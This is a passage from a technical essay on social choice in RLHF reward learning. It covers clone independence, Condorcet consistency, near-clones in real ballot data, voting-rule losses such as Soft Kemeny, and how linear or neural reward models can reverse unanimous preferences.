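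The proof can fail on real datasets in two ways. If annotators in Kenya and Brazil judge different responses, the weights differ between the groups. And if the groups contribute unequally to different pairs, α varies from pair to pair. Suppose x beats y 55 per cent of the time in both groups. In group 1, x beats z 90 per cent of the time and y beats z 85 per cent of the time, while in group 2 the figures are 30 and 25. With equal weights, x leads y in both groups. But if group 2 supplies 90 per cent of the comparisons between x and z, and group 1 supplies 90 per cent of those between y and z, the pooled averages are 0.47 for x and 0.58 for y, so y leads. The standard fit has the same weakness.

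### Missing the majority's favourite

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives a five-person example in which the Borda count does not elect the Condorcet winner. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the first choice of a majority, so it beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red wins the Borda count by seven points to six.

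Under the weighted fit, red's lead over blue is 0.5 · w(green) − 0.1, so red wins whenever green's cell covers more than a fifth of the response space S. More weight on green helps red, even though nobody ranks green first, because red beats green unanimously and blue beats it only 60 per cent of the time.

A Condorcet winner can fail to rank first, but it cannot rank last. It beats every opponent more than half the time, so its W is above ½. The average of W over all responses, with each response counted by its weight, is ½ because every win for one response is a loss for another, so some other response must score below ½.

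The weighted fit is not neutral, as the same colours show. If red has a weight of 0.15, blue 0.35 and green 0.50, red wins with 0.715 to blue's 0.565. If red and green then trade places on every ballot but keep their positions in S, a neutral rule would make green the winner. Instead blue wins, with 0.565 to green's 0.540, because the response everyone ranks below green is now red, which has little weight.

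They also show that clones in Tideman's sense can change the winner when they lie far apart. Let S be the interval from 0 to 1, with green at 0.1, blue at 0.2 and red at 0.8. Green's weight is 0.15, so blue wins. Then someone adds lime at 1, and all five people rank it just below green. Lime takes a weight of 0.10, entirely from red. Green and lime together now weigh 0.25, which is above the threshold of a fifth, so red wins. Lime is a perfect clone of green on the ballots, but its distance from green in the embedding makes it count as a new kind of answer.

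*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that the standard fit can contradict a consistent majority ordering even when every pair receives the same number of comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF respects majorities and Condorcet winners if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Every observed share is then 0 or 1, and the fit counts wins, but the "majority" on each pair is one person's answer. If 60 per cent of people prefer blue to red, that one label will still favour red 40 per cent of the time.

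How much this failure matters depends on how often a Condorcet winner exists. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* also cites a theorem that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows, but as worded this cannot be true of a short list of responses. With three responses and random rankings, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9 per cent as annotators are added. Cycles become likely as the list of responses gets longer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that there must be a cycle if there is no Condorcet winner, but that when there is a winner, there can still be a cycle among the other responses. Delemazure cites research finding that large political elections usually have a Condorcet winner.

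### Three rules that ignore perfect clones

Several voting rules are independent of clones in Tideman's sense. The best known are instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method.

Instant-runoff voting, the single-seat form of the single transferable vote, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, moves those ballots to each voter's next choice, and repeats. Clones do not split the vote for long, because when one is eliminated its ballots pass to another. The rule can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Suppose 40 per cent of voters rank a, b, c, 35 per cent rank c, b, a, and 25 per cent rank b, a, c. Candidate b would beat a by 60 to 40 and c by 65 to 35, but has the fewest first choices and is eliminated first. Instant-runoff also needs each voter's whole ranking, which pairwise comparisons from different annotators do not provide.

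Ranked Pairs, which Tideman designed to be independent of clones, needs only the pairwise shares. It sorts the head-to-head contests from the most to the least decisive and locks in each result in turn, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already locked in. In the a, b, c example, it works as follows:

1. The most decisive results are a over b and b over c, both by 64 per cent to 36. They do not conflict, so the rule locks in both.
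2. The remaining result is c over a, by 55 to 45. It would complete a cycle, so the rule skips it.

The ranking is a, b, c. If an exact copy of c is added, the rule also locks in b's 64 to 36 win over the copy and skips the copy's 55 to 45 win over a. The copy ties with c, so those two can go in either order, but a still comes first. Further exact copies don't change this, and an inexact copy is also harmless here if its win rates against a and b are within about 4.5 percentage points of c's, because b's win over the copy then still ranks ahead of the copy's win over a.

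The Schulze method uses the same shares but compares chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory, and x finishes ahead of y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain from y to x. In the example, a beats b directly with 64 per cent. The only chain from b to a goes through c, and its narrowest victory is 55 per cent, so a finishes ahead of b. The full ranking is again a, b, c, with or without the copy.

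Ranked Pairs and Schulze both elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, but they violate reinforcement, which requires that if two groups choose the same alternative, the merged group chooses it too. Both rules choose a in the a, b, c population. They also choose a in a second group of equal size where a is the Condorcet winner, beating b and c with 51 per cent each, and c beats b with 80 per cent. When the two groups are merged, c beats a with 52 per cent and b with 58 per cent, so both rules must choose c.

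### Computation, ties and unseen responses

These rules are quick to compute when there are no ties. The number of steps in the usual Schulze algorithm grows with the cube of the number of responses, reaching about a billion for 1,000 responses. Collecting the data takes more effort. The weighted fit needs only each response's average win rate, but Ranked Pairs and Schulze depend on contests between individual pairs of responses. With 1,000 responses, measuring those contests equally well takes about a thousand times as many comparisons.

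Ties are a bigger problem for Ranked Pairs, as *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* explains. When two contests are equally decisive, the order in which the rule locks them in can change the winner.

| How Ranked Pairs handles ties | Independent of clones | Treats voters equally | Fast to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns everyone who wins under some order | No | Yes | No (NP-hard) |
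| Follows one chosen voter's ranking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lets each voter break ties and returns all the resulting winners | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Exact ties between contests are rare in a national election but would be common in preference data. If five annotators judge each pair, the winner's margin can only be one, three or five votes, so the 499,500 contests among 1,000 responses would fall into three groups of ties. The second and third methods also need voters who have ranked all the candidates, and no annotator ranks 1,000 responses.

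Even a perfect ranking could not serve as a reward model, because further training needs the size of each reward gap and Ranked Pairs gives only an order. A ranking of existing responses also doesn't show where a new one belongs. Developers could train a neural network to predict the outcome of any pairwise comparison, then run Ranked Pairs on a fresh sample of responses each time, which would take 120 predictions for 16 responses. This would choose among finished responses, but it would not supply the score that RLHF trains on.

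### Near-clones on real ballots

Two candidates are perfect clones only if every voter ranks them next to each other, so a single ballot that separates them breaks the condition. In a January 2026 study, Delemazure examines what happens when candidates are only nearly clones, using two measures of their distance from perfect clones. The measure α is the share of voters who do not rank the two next to each other, and β is the average number of candidates ranked between them.

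The measures can order pairs of candidates differently. In one of Delemazure's examples, ten voters rank 100 candidates. Nine voters put two of the candidates side by side, and the tenth puts one of them first and the other last, so α is only 0.1 but β is 9.8. Another pair has one candidate between them on four ballots and none on the other six, so α and β are both 0.4.

The strictest requirement is that removing either of two near-clones should leave the winner unchanged, unless the removed one had won, in which case the other should win. No rule that follows the majority in two-candidate races can meet this requirement for any positive α or β. Suppose 50 voters rank a, b, c, another 50 rank c, b, a, and one ranks a, c, b. Only the last voter ranks another candidate between a and b, and nobody ranks one between b and c. If a wins, then b should win once a withdraws, but c beats b by 51 to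 50. If b wins, then c should win once b withdraws, but a beats c by 51 to 50. If c wins, then b should win once c withdraws, but a beats b by 51 to 50.

Delemazure therefore tries a weaker requirement, that at least one of the two near-clones can withdraw without affecting the result. With four or more candidates, instant-runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze all fail even this, however small α or β is. The instant-runoff counterexample looks like this with 405 voters:

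| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 100 | a, b, c, d |
| 100 | b, a, c, d |
| 100 | d, a, b, c |
| 101 | c, d, a, b |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |

Only the last four voters separate a from b, so α is about 0.01. Candidate d has 100 first choices, one fewer than c, and goes out first. Candidate a eventually wins. If b withdraws, two of b's voters move to d, so c goes out first instead. All of c's ballots then pass to d, who beats a by 203 to 202. By symmetry, d also wins if a withdraws.

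These counterexamples rely on very close contests. In the one for Ranked Pairs and Schulze, a and b become more like clones as the electorate grows, but no other contest is ever decided by more than 12 votes. The theorem shows that no fixed degree of similarity is always enough, but not that near-clones change a clear result.

With three candidates and a single winner, however, Ranked Pairs and Schulze always meet the weaker requirement, and instant-runoff meets it when α is at most a third. Ranked Pairs and Schulze also meet it with more candidates if there is a Condorcet winner, because at least one of the near-clones must lose, and removing a loser cannot change that winner. They also meet it when the number of voters is odd and the smallest group of candidates that beats everyone outside it has at most three members.

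Delemazure then looked for near-clones in three sets of real rankings:

- **Scottish local elections.** None of the 1,070 elections had a pair of perfect clones, even though parties often ran several candidates. The closest pair in each election had an average α of 0.24 and β of 0.44. Of the 664 pairs with α up to 0.2, 99.4 per cent came from the same party.
- **Figure skating.** Perfect clones appeared in 22 of 48 competitions, which had seven to nine judges each. The closest pairs had an average α of 0.09 and β of 0.135.
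- **Mini-juries.** Perfect clones appeared in 36.5 per cent of 2,581 deliberations, compared with 17.3 per cent for random rankings of the same size.

Of the three, the mini-juries are the closest to RLHF. In each, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to sum up the group's opinions. The next table shows how often each rule passed the strict test when one statement in a pair was removed. Near-clones here are pairs with 0 < α ≤ 0.2, meaning that exactly one of the five jurors separated them.

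| Rule | Mini-juries, perfect clones | Mini-juries, near-clones | Scottish elections, near-clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 100% | 85% | 94% |
| Ranked Pairs | 100% | 83% | 94% |
| Borda count | 91% | 71% | 84% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% | 84% |

In the skating data, all four rules passed every time because there was usually a clear winner. Elsewhere, the rules that are unaffected by perfect clones are also more robust to imperfect ones, despite the theorem. The Borda count, which the standard reward fit imitates, failed for 29 per cent of the near-clones in the mini-juries, against 17 per cent for Ranked Pairs. With only five voters, one ballot can change a result, so there should be fewer failures of both kinds with larger groups of annotators. Delemazure did not test the weighted estimator, which would also need the text of the statements.

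Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible rule can tolerate near-clones when there are four or more candidates, and suggests studying randomized rules whose winning probabilities change only slightly, much as rewards do under the weighted fit.

### Choosing the right clone

Independence of clones protects the group but not the best member of it. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* gives an example with 12 voters, in which a₁ and a₂ are clones:

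| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a₁, a₂, b, c |
| 2 | a₂, a₁, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a₂, a₁ |
| 3 | c, a₂, a₁, b |

Instant-runoff voting eliminates a₂ first, then c, and elects a₁. But nine of the 12 voters prefer a₂ to a₁. If a₁ and a₂ had first run as a single candidate, that candidate would have won, and a₂ would then have beaten a₁.

Composition consistency requires a rule to give the same result as this two-stage procedure for every way of dividing the candidates into sets of clones. The paper proves that any rule with this property is also independent of clones. Schulze isn't composition-consistent, because the chains of victories it uses to compare two clones can pass through candidates outside their clone set. In a 15-voter example, b and c are clones and b beats c by eight votes to seven, but longer chains through the other two candidates are equally strong in both directions, so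 b and c tie under Schulze. Ranked Pairs is composition-consistent if one chosen voter breaks ties, but not if every voter does so in turn. No deterministic rule can satisfy both composition consistency and reinforcement.

The paper also shows how to make any neutral rule clone-resistant. An algorithm finds all the sets of clones, arranges them in a tree, applies the rule to the largest sets, and then works down the tree, applying the rule again inside the winning set. With n voters and m candidates, building the tree takes time proportional to n · m³. The modified rule still treats voters equally and elects Condorcet winners if the original did. However, it behaves differently from the original only when there are perfect clones, and the Scottish data suggest that there usually are none when there are many voters.

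No rule that returns whole rankings and treats voters equally can be composition-consistent. Suppose one voter ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a, so that a and b are clones, and so are b and c. Every two-way contest is a tie, so a rule that treats voters equally must allow both orders. Treating a and b as one candidate makes b, a, c an acceptable ranking, but treating b and c as one candidate rules it out, because a stands between them. This kind of tie cannot occur with an odd number of voters, and the paper sketches a way around the problem. The theorem also concerns strict rankings, whereas a reward model can give all three candidates the same score.

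Even under a rule that makes clones harmless, a candidate who doubts this may drop out for fear of splitting the vote. In 2022, Berker and colleagues called a rule obviously independent of clones if it can run as a "clocked election", which eliminates candidates one at a time and meets two conditions. First, deleting all but the last surviving clone from the list of eliminated candidates must always leave a list that would have occurred if the deleted clones had not run. Second, an observer who sees all the working so far but can do almost no calculation must be unable to name a future loser for certain. This excludes tricks such as computing the result secretly and then reading out the losers.

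Instant-runoff passes because it works in rounds. Ranked Pairs passes because a candidate is eliminated as soon as the rule locks in a defeat against them. Schulze fails because it has no natural rounds. Even when a is known to finish ahead of b, the next candidate can finish above, between or below them.

The 2025 paper, which has several of the same authors, describes this definition as identical to composition consistency. The two cannot be identical, because instant-runoff passes the 2022 test but fails composition consistency in the 12-voter example. The 2025 paper's account of obviousness is easier to apply. Under a composition-consistent rule, the organisers can wait until a set of clones has won before asking its members whether they want to stand, so standing obviously cannot hurt the set. Such decisions arise in public rankings such as Chatbot Arena, where companies choose whether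 to enter their models and can easily enter several versions of one, but not for responses in a dataset.

### Putting a voting rule into the loss

Another approach keeps the reward model, which can score new responses, and changes the loss so that fitting it imitates a different voting rule. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) propose two such losses in *Differential Voting*. Both apply to one comparison at a time, so developers could use them in ordinary training.

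Their Soft Kemeny loss imitates the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that disagrees with as few of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. Suppose x beat y in a comparison and Δ is the fitted reward gap r(x) − r(y). The two losses for that comparison are

standard: log(1 + e^(−Δ/τ))

Soft Kemeny: 1 / (1 + e^(Δ/τ))

where τ is a positive constant. If the model wrongly puts y ahead by 5 points, and τ is 1, the standard loss is about 5 and the Soft Kemeny loss about 1. At 10 points, the standard loss doubles while the Soft Kemeny loss barely moves. As τ approaches zero, the Soft Kemeny loss becomes 1 for a wrong order and 0 for a right one, so minimising it means minimising the number of disagreements. An and colleagues prove that the fitted rankings then approach the Kemeny ranking, or the best available one if the model cannot represent it.

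Their Soft Copeland loss is meant to imitate the Copeland rule, which counts majority victories. For the same comparison, it is

−tanh[ k · (σ(Δ/τ) − ½) ] + (λ/2) · Δ²

where k controls how sharply the first term switches between −1 and 1. The theorem for this loss covers one pair at a time, and shows that the best reward gap for that pair has the same sign as the majority's preference. It does not show that minimising the total over many pairs gives the Copeland ranking, and in general it doesn't. When k is large and λ is small, the loss for each comparison is close to −1 if the rewards have the right order and 1 if they have the wrong one. Averaged over annotators, that is again a count of disagreements, so the fit approaches the Kemeny ranking. The two rules differ in the a, b, c example with one copy of c, where Copeland puts b first and Kemeny puts a first.

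An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic preferences among five, seven or nine alternatives, with a separate reward for each alternative. When the simulated annotators disagreed, soft Kemeny always ranked the Condorcet winner first if one existed, while the standard loss often did not. The experiments did not include text, neural reward models or clones.

Clones would be a problem because the Kemeny rule is not independent of them. In the a, b, c example, the ranking a, b, c contradicts the majority that prefers c to a by a margin of 0.10, and the ranking b, c, a contradicts the majority that prefers a to b by 0.28. Each extra copy of c adds another 0.10 to the total for a, b, c and nothing to the total for b, c, a. With two extra copies, the totals are 0.30 and 0.28, so b replaces a in first place.

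Developers could fix this by multiplying each comparison's Soft Kemeny loss by w(x) · w(y), as in the weighted fit. There is no known test of this combination, but some of its properties follow directly when τ is close to zero and the win rates are exact:

- Exact copies share the original's weight, so their disagreements add up to the original's and the ranking of the other responses stays the same.
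- A Condorcet winner still comes first. If it did not, moving it to the top would change only contests that it wins by majority, so the weighted disagreement would fall.
- Unanimity survives. If y stood above x although everyone preferred x, then either moving x to just above y or moving y to just below x would reduce the disagreement.
- If the same ranking is best for two groups that judge the same responses, it is best for the pooled group, because the disagreements add up.

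The last property is weaker than reinforcement for winners, which the merged-group example rules out. The combination would also depend on the embedding, as the weighted fit does, so it would not be neutral. Where majorities form a cycle, a response that is a clone according to the ballots but lies far away in the embedding could still change the result.

It would also be harder to train. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, and training with the smooth version can get stuck. An and colleagues point out that its gradient vanishes for pairs the model confidently orders correctly, but by the same formula it also vanishes for pairs the model confidently orders incorrectly. When such a pair is 5 points apart and τ is 1, the gradient is about 150 times weaker than under the standard loss. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests adding different losses together to balance majority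 rule against stable training. Such a mixture may be necessary anyway, because as τ approaches zero the Soft Kemeny loss determines only the order of the rewards, and the final stage of RLHF also needs their sizes.

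## Unanimity when the reward model is limited

If every response can have its own reward, the standard and weighted fits both respect unanimous preferences. But a neural reward model computes every score from the same parameters, so raising one response's score changes others. It can therefore rank y above x even when everyone prefers x, and near-copies of responses are the simplest way to cause this.

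### How shared parameters tie scores together

Developers often build a reward model by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that outputs one number. The language model turns a prompt and response into a list of features x, and the new layer computes

r(x) = θ · x

which multiplies each feature by its own parameter in θ and adds up the results. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers train the features as well, so fixed features are a simplification. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* builds its model of "linear social choice" on this simplification. Each annotator has a personal θ and ranks responses by θ · x, and the fit has to find one θ for everybody.

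A linear reward can produce only some rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses whose single feature has values 0, 1 and 2. The middle response can never come first or last, which rules out four of the six rankings. With two features and ten responses, a linear reward can produce at most 90 of the 3.6 million possible rankings.

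Extra features help because a linear reward with d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, unless their feature vectors are affinely dependent. A model with thousands of features could therefore rank four answers to one prompt in any order, but the same θ also determines the rankings for every other prompt.

### A unanimous preference that the fit reverses

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that fitting a linear reward model can reverse a preference that all annotators share, for a wide class of losses. The loss for each comparison must depend on the fitted reward gap and be lower at some gap than at zero. It must also either be strictly convex, or be convex and never decrease as the gap shifts toward the rejected response. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and holds even if developers know every annotator's complete ranking.

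Hollender and Kraiczy restate the counterexample with two groups of annotators, whose parameters are (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The responses are a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0), plus a slightly shifted copy of each. In the table, two thirds of the annotators belong to the first group, and everyone always chooses the response they prefer. The last column shows the Bradley-Terry fit.

| Response | Position | First camp's reward | Second camp's reward | Fitted reward |
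|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.936 |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.931 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.480 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.475 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

Both camps prefer c′ to c, but the fit ranks c above c′. The fit therefore also violates pairwise majority consistency, since the first camp is a majority and ranks c′ above c.

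The published proof places c′ slightly lower, where the first camp would prefer c. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof uses an incorrect θ and that the theorem holds once θ is corrected. For the Bradley-Terry loss, moving c′ to the position in the table also fixes the proof.

The copies cause the failure. With only a, b and c, two parameters are enough to produce any pair of reward gaps, so the linear fit matches the unrestricted one. Copying all three responses repeats each of their comparisons four times, which barely moves the best θ, now about (0.46, 0.02). It also adds a very short comparison between c and c′, whose loss is close to ln 2 (0.693) whichever of the two is ranked higher. The longer comparisons, on which the camps disagree, therefore determine θ, and θ then sets the order of c and c′. If c′ moves away from c in the same direction, the fit orders them correctly once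 the first coordinate of c′ is below about −0.07.

If all annotators agreed, a longer θ could satisfy more comparisons, but when they disagree, large gaps between rewards are penalized. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget, and show that unanimity can fail even with one annotator if something else limits the length of θ. Suppose the annotator's parameters are (0.5, 1), the responses are at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−δ, δ) for a tiny δ, and θ must have length 1. The annotator prefers the third response to the second. However, only the first response's leads over the other two are large enough to matter, so the best θ points almost exactly along (1, 0) and ranks the third response last.

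A reward error of 0.004 hardly matters for c and c′ themselves, since it changes the language model's odds by only 4 per cent even at β = 10. But a linear reward repeats the mistake on every pair that differs in the same direction, including responses that nobody has compared. Both camps would rate a new response at (−1, 2) one point above c, while the fit puts it about 0.41 below c. At β = 10, this gap multiplies the odds in favour of c by about 60.

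### What distinctness weights change

No published theorem establishes how Procaccia and colleagues' distinctness weights affect unanimity when rewards are linear, but the effect can be derived from the loss.

As c′ approaches c, the comparison between them has less and less influence on θ if its weight is bounded, because that influence is at most the weight times the distance between c and c′. The other comparisons determine a limiting θ, and the sign of θ · (c′ − c) determines which copy ranks first. Linearity already makes the copies' rewards almost equal, since they differ by at most the length of θ times the distance between the copies. The weights affect the limiting θ, but they do not favour one that orders the copies correctly.

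The weights do not restore unanimity in the counterexample. Suppose the space of responses, S, is the rectangle with opposite corners at (−1, −1) and (3, 2), and the penalty λ is negligible. As the copies converge on their originals, the pairs' joint weights approach 0.37 for a, 0.26 for b and 0.37 for c, and θ approaches (0.44, 0). The fit still ranks c above c′. This satisfies the definition of robustness to approximate clones, which allows small errors in either direction.

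Two conditions affect the result:

- **Smooth win rates.** The robustness theorem assumes that near-copies have similar win rates, whereas here c′ wins every comparison with c however close they are. Smoothness alone does not solve the problem. If annotators follow Bradley-Terry models with five times the rewards in the table, the equally weighted fit approaches (0.46, 0.02) and still reverses the order. With the rewards as they stand, it approaches (0.21, 0.42) and gets the order right, because noisier choices reveal more about how strong each preference is.
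- **The shape of S.** If c's cell covers more than about 51 per cent of S, and a and b share the rest equally, θ moves far enough to respect both camps. This would be luck, since the weights depend on where responses lie and not on who prefers them.

Developers who merged c and c′ would get a tie instead of a reversal. The tie is harmless if the two are really interchangeable, but not if the embedding has put a sentence next to its negation.

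### Polynomials and small neural networks

A more flexible reward function does not necessarily solve this problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, even with only two features and three annotators. Their proof assumes that the loss is strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at a tie, as the Bradley-Terry loss is.

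In their construction, two annotators value only the first feature, x, and one values only the second, y. Nearly all the responses lie on downward-sloping lines, along which y falls by more than x rises, so the reward −x − y reproduces the majority's ranking of these responses. For degree d, they place d + 1 responses on each of d lines, which makes −x − y the only polynomial that achieves the best possible loss. They then add a near-copy of the response at (0, 0), with slightly more of both features. All three annotators prefer the copy, but the fitted polynomial gives it a lower reward.

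This takes d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, which is eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A polynomial of higher degree could fit any one of these datasets, but it would fail on some larger dataset.

The result for neural networks is narrower and covers only those with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. For every width of at least 2, there is a finite limit on parameter size under which the best network can violate unanimity. The theorem does not show this for every limit, and it does not address majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers of a fixed size.

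### Would richer features help?

More detailed features make it easier to respect unanimity. A third feature that separated c′ from c would let the linear reward rank them correctly without affecting a and b. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* argues that richer features also have a drawback, because they expose disagreements that no single reward can fit.

The paper splits the avoidable part of the Bradley-Terry loss into two terms. The "embedding loss" comes from features that give different responses the same description. The "agreement cost" comes from win rates that no single set of rewards could produce, even with perfect features. Finer features reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost.

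Its smallest example has three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each two thirds of the time. A model that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three, but no rewards reproduce the cycle. Both models predict 50 per cent for every comparison and have the same avoidable loss, about 0.057 per comparison. This loss is all embedding loss in the one-feature model and all agreement cost in the two-feature model.

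The example shows why "tradeoff" is a little misleading. A reward function with finer features can always ignore the extra detail, so adding features cannot raise the total loss when the function is fitted exactly to the whole population. In the paper's experiments, which included joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, which must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting or limited data. The agreement cost also differs from reversing a unanimous preference. It measures errors in predicted win rates, and a reward function can make those errors while still ranking every unanimous pair correctly.

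### Comparisons in every direction

Hollender and Kraiczy also look for a remedy in the data. In the linear model, a comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' features. The direction of this difference determines which annotators prefer which response, and its length determines how much the comparison can influence the fit. The counterexample has long comparisons in a few directions and a very short one in the direction everyone agrees on.

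A linear fit provably respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length. The loss must also be convex, bounded below, never decreasing, and increasing at a tie, and at least two annotators must have different priorities. The guarantee extends to responses outside the training data, so whenever every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher fitted reward.

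With such even coverage, the loss for one annotator depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that annotator's parameters. Suppose θ ranks a pair in the opposite order from every annotator. Turning θ towards the direction they all prefer, without changing its length, reduces its angle to every annotator's parameters. This lowers every annotator's loss, so the original θ was not the best fit.

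With the Bradley-Terry loss, symmetry implies that the fitted θ points in the same direction as the average of the annotators' parameter vectors, each scaled to length 1. In the counterexample, that direction is (0.14, 0.47), which ranks c′ above c, as both camps want.

Unanimity can fail if the lengths are unequal. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample, whose proof they completed with GPT-6, in which the directions are evenly spread but the lengths vary like the radius of an ellipse. Two nearly opposite camps of annotators, almost equal in size, are then enough to violate unanimity. However, lengths can vary at random without violating unanimity if their distribution is the same in every direction and for every annotator.

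Even perfect coverage does not guarantee agreement with majorities. In the counterexample, the first camp is a majority by itself, so majority consistency requires θ to point along (1, 1). The first camp prefers a response at (1, −0.5) to one at (0, 0), but a fit along (0.14, 0.47) ranks them in reverse. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable here. With two camps, it would make the reward jump from one camp's priorities to the other's as one camp's share passed 50 per cent, whereas averaging changes the reward gradually.

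### Combining even directions with distinctness weights

Developers can make the lengths equal by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. But then the feature difference between a response and its near-copy is as long as any other, which interferes with the distinctness weights.

Suppose a, b and c each have a third of the weight, and c then splits its third equally with its copy c′. All differences have length 1, and the annotators are the same as before. The rewards below are relative to c, in the limit as c′ approaches c.

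| Response | Before adding c′ | After adding c′ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.63 | 1.75 |
| b | 0.95 | 1.49 |

The fit now ranks c′ above c, as everyone wants. But b's reward rises by about 0.54 however close the copy is, so the method is no longer robust to approximate clones. The direction of the new comparison depends on how a small change of wording happens to move the embedding, and that direction now substantially influences θ. Leaving out comparisons between near-copies would restore robustness but also remove the evidence that everyone prefers c′ to c.

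The two goals are compatible in the ideal case, where the total weight stays evenly spread over all directions and θ therefore depends only on the annotators. Adding a copy then changes no existing reward, and the copy's reward differs from the original's by at most the length of θ times the distance between the copy and the original. Researchers who choose the questions could approximate this even spread by asking about random directions.

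With an existing dataset, developers could apply the distinctness weights to directions instead of responses. Each comparison would count in proportion to the share of all directions nearest to its own. Comparing c with a distant response gives nearly the same direction as comparing c′ with it, so those two comparisons would share their weight. The comparison between c and c′ would still get its own weight, which would be small only if other comparisons pointed in similar directions. Embeddings with 1,536 dimensions have far too many directions for the other comparisons to cover them that closely.

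No known experiment tests either combination. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open both reweighting and how many random comparisons would be enough.

### A voting rule for linear rewards

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* replaces the loss with an adaptation of the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins. However, a linear reward may be unable to produce the Copeland ranking. For example, the responses might include a compromise at (¼, ¼, ¼) and others at distance 1 from zero in both directions along each axis. The compromise may beat every other response by majority, but a linear reward cannot rank it first because one of the responses on the axes always scores higher.

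Any rule that produces linear rewards from majority results alone must violate unanimity for some electorate. The paper shows this by constructing nine responses for which no linear reward can put the majority's favourite first. The rule must therefore put some other response above the favourite, and for any such response, some electorate with the same majorities unanimously prefers the favourite to it.

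The proposed rule, "leximax Copeland subject to PO", also uses the list of unanimous preferences. It fills the ranking from the top:

1. It takes the unplaced responses in order of their Copeland scores.
2. For each one, it checks whether some θ could put that response in the next position while keeping the positions already filled and respecting every unanimous preference.
3. It places the first response that passes, then moves on to the next position.

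The rule respects unanimity, and it reproduces the majority ordering if one exists and a linear reward can produce it. A response that most annotators rank first comes first, and the winner stays first if an annotator moves it up their ballot. Developers need only the majority result for each pair and the unanimous preferences, not complete rankings, and they could estimate these from samples.

Each check is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, but 1,000 responses could require about 500,000 checks. The rule also determines only the order of the responses. Many values of θ produce the same order with different reward gaps, so developers would still have to choose a value before training the language model.

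The rule can also give two groups the same complete ranking separately but a different one when they are merged, because Copeland scores do not add up across groups. The paper compares the rule with a linear version of the Kemeny rule, which picks the achievable ranking with the fewest disagreements.

| Rule | Respects unanimity | Reproduces an achievable majority ordering | Keeps a ranking that both groups share |
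|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Kemeny | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linear Kemeny, with unanimity enforced | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leximax Copeland subject to PO | Yes | Yes | No |

When the rewards are unrestricted, the Kemeny rule satisfies unanimity without an added constraint, so the conflict in the table comes from restricting the rewards to linear ones.

Leximax Copeland is not robust to clones either. If there are enough features to produce every ranking, it is the same as the ordinary Copeland rule, whose winner can change when someone adds a copy of an alternative in a majority cycle.

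### Allowing exceptions for individual responses

The rule also assumes that each annotator's ranking comes from a linear reward. If it does not, there may be no θ that respects all the unanimous preferences, and Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule then returns nothing. They propose to let each response depart from the linear reward by its own adjustment:

r(x) = θ · x + s(x)

A single linear program finds the smallest total adjustment that respects all unanimous preferences and the majority preferences that its method of breaking cycles keeps. The program always has a solution, and any Condorcet winner comes first. But the adjustments exist only for responses in the dataset, so the linear part alone determines the reward of a new response. A second version of the program therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison that it gets wrong or decides by too small a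 margin.

They tested this version on the mini-jury data that Delemazure also used. Each trial combined 500 juries, with 768 features for each of the 2,000 statements. The results below are for the linear part alone.

| | Bradley-Terry fit | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences reversed | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Other majority preferences reversed | 22.7% | 1.7% |

The Bradley-Terry failures therefore also occur outside constructed examples, although the paper does not report whether the reversed pairs were near-copies. The comparison favours the linear program, which targets these violations directly. It also uses the same preferences for fitting and testing, so it does not show which method would rank new statements better.

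The linear program does not protect against clones. To break majority cycles quickly, it orders responses by how many contests they lose and drops the majority preferences that conflict with that order. Clones add contests, so they can change which majority preferences the program keeps.

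## Choosing at random among responses: maximal lotteries and Nash learning

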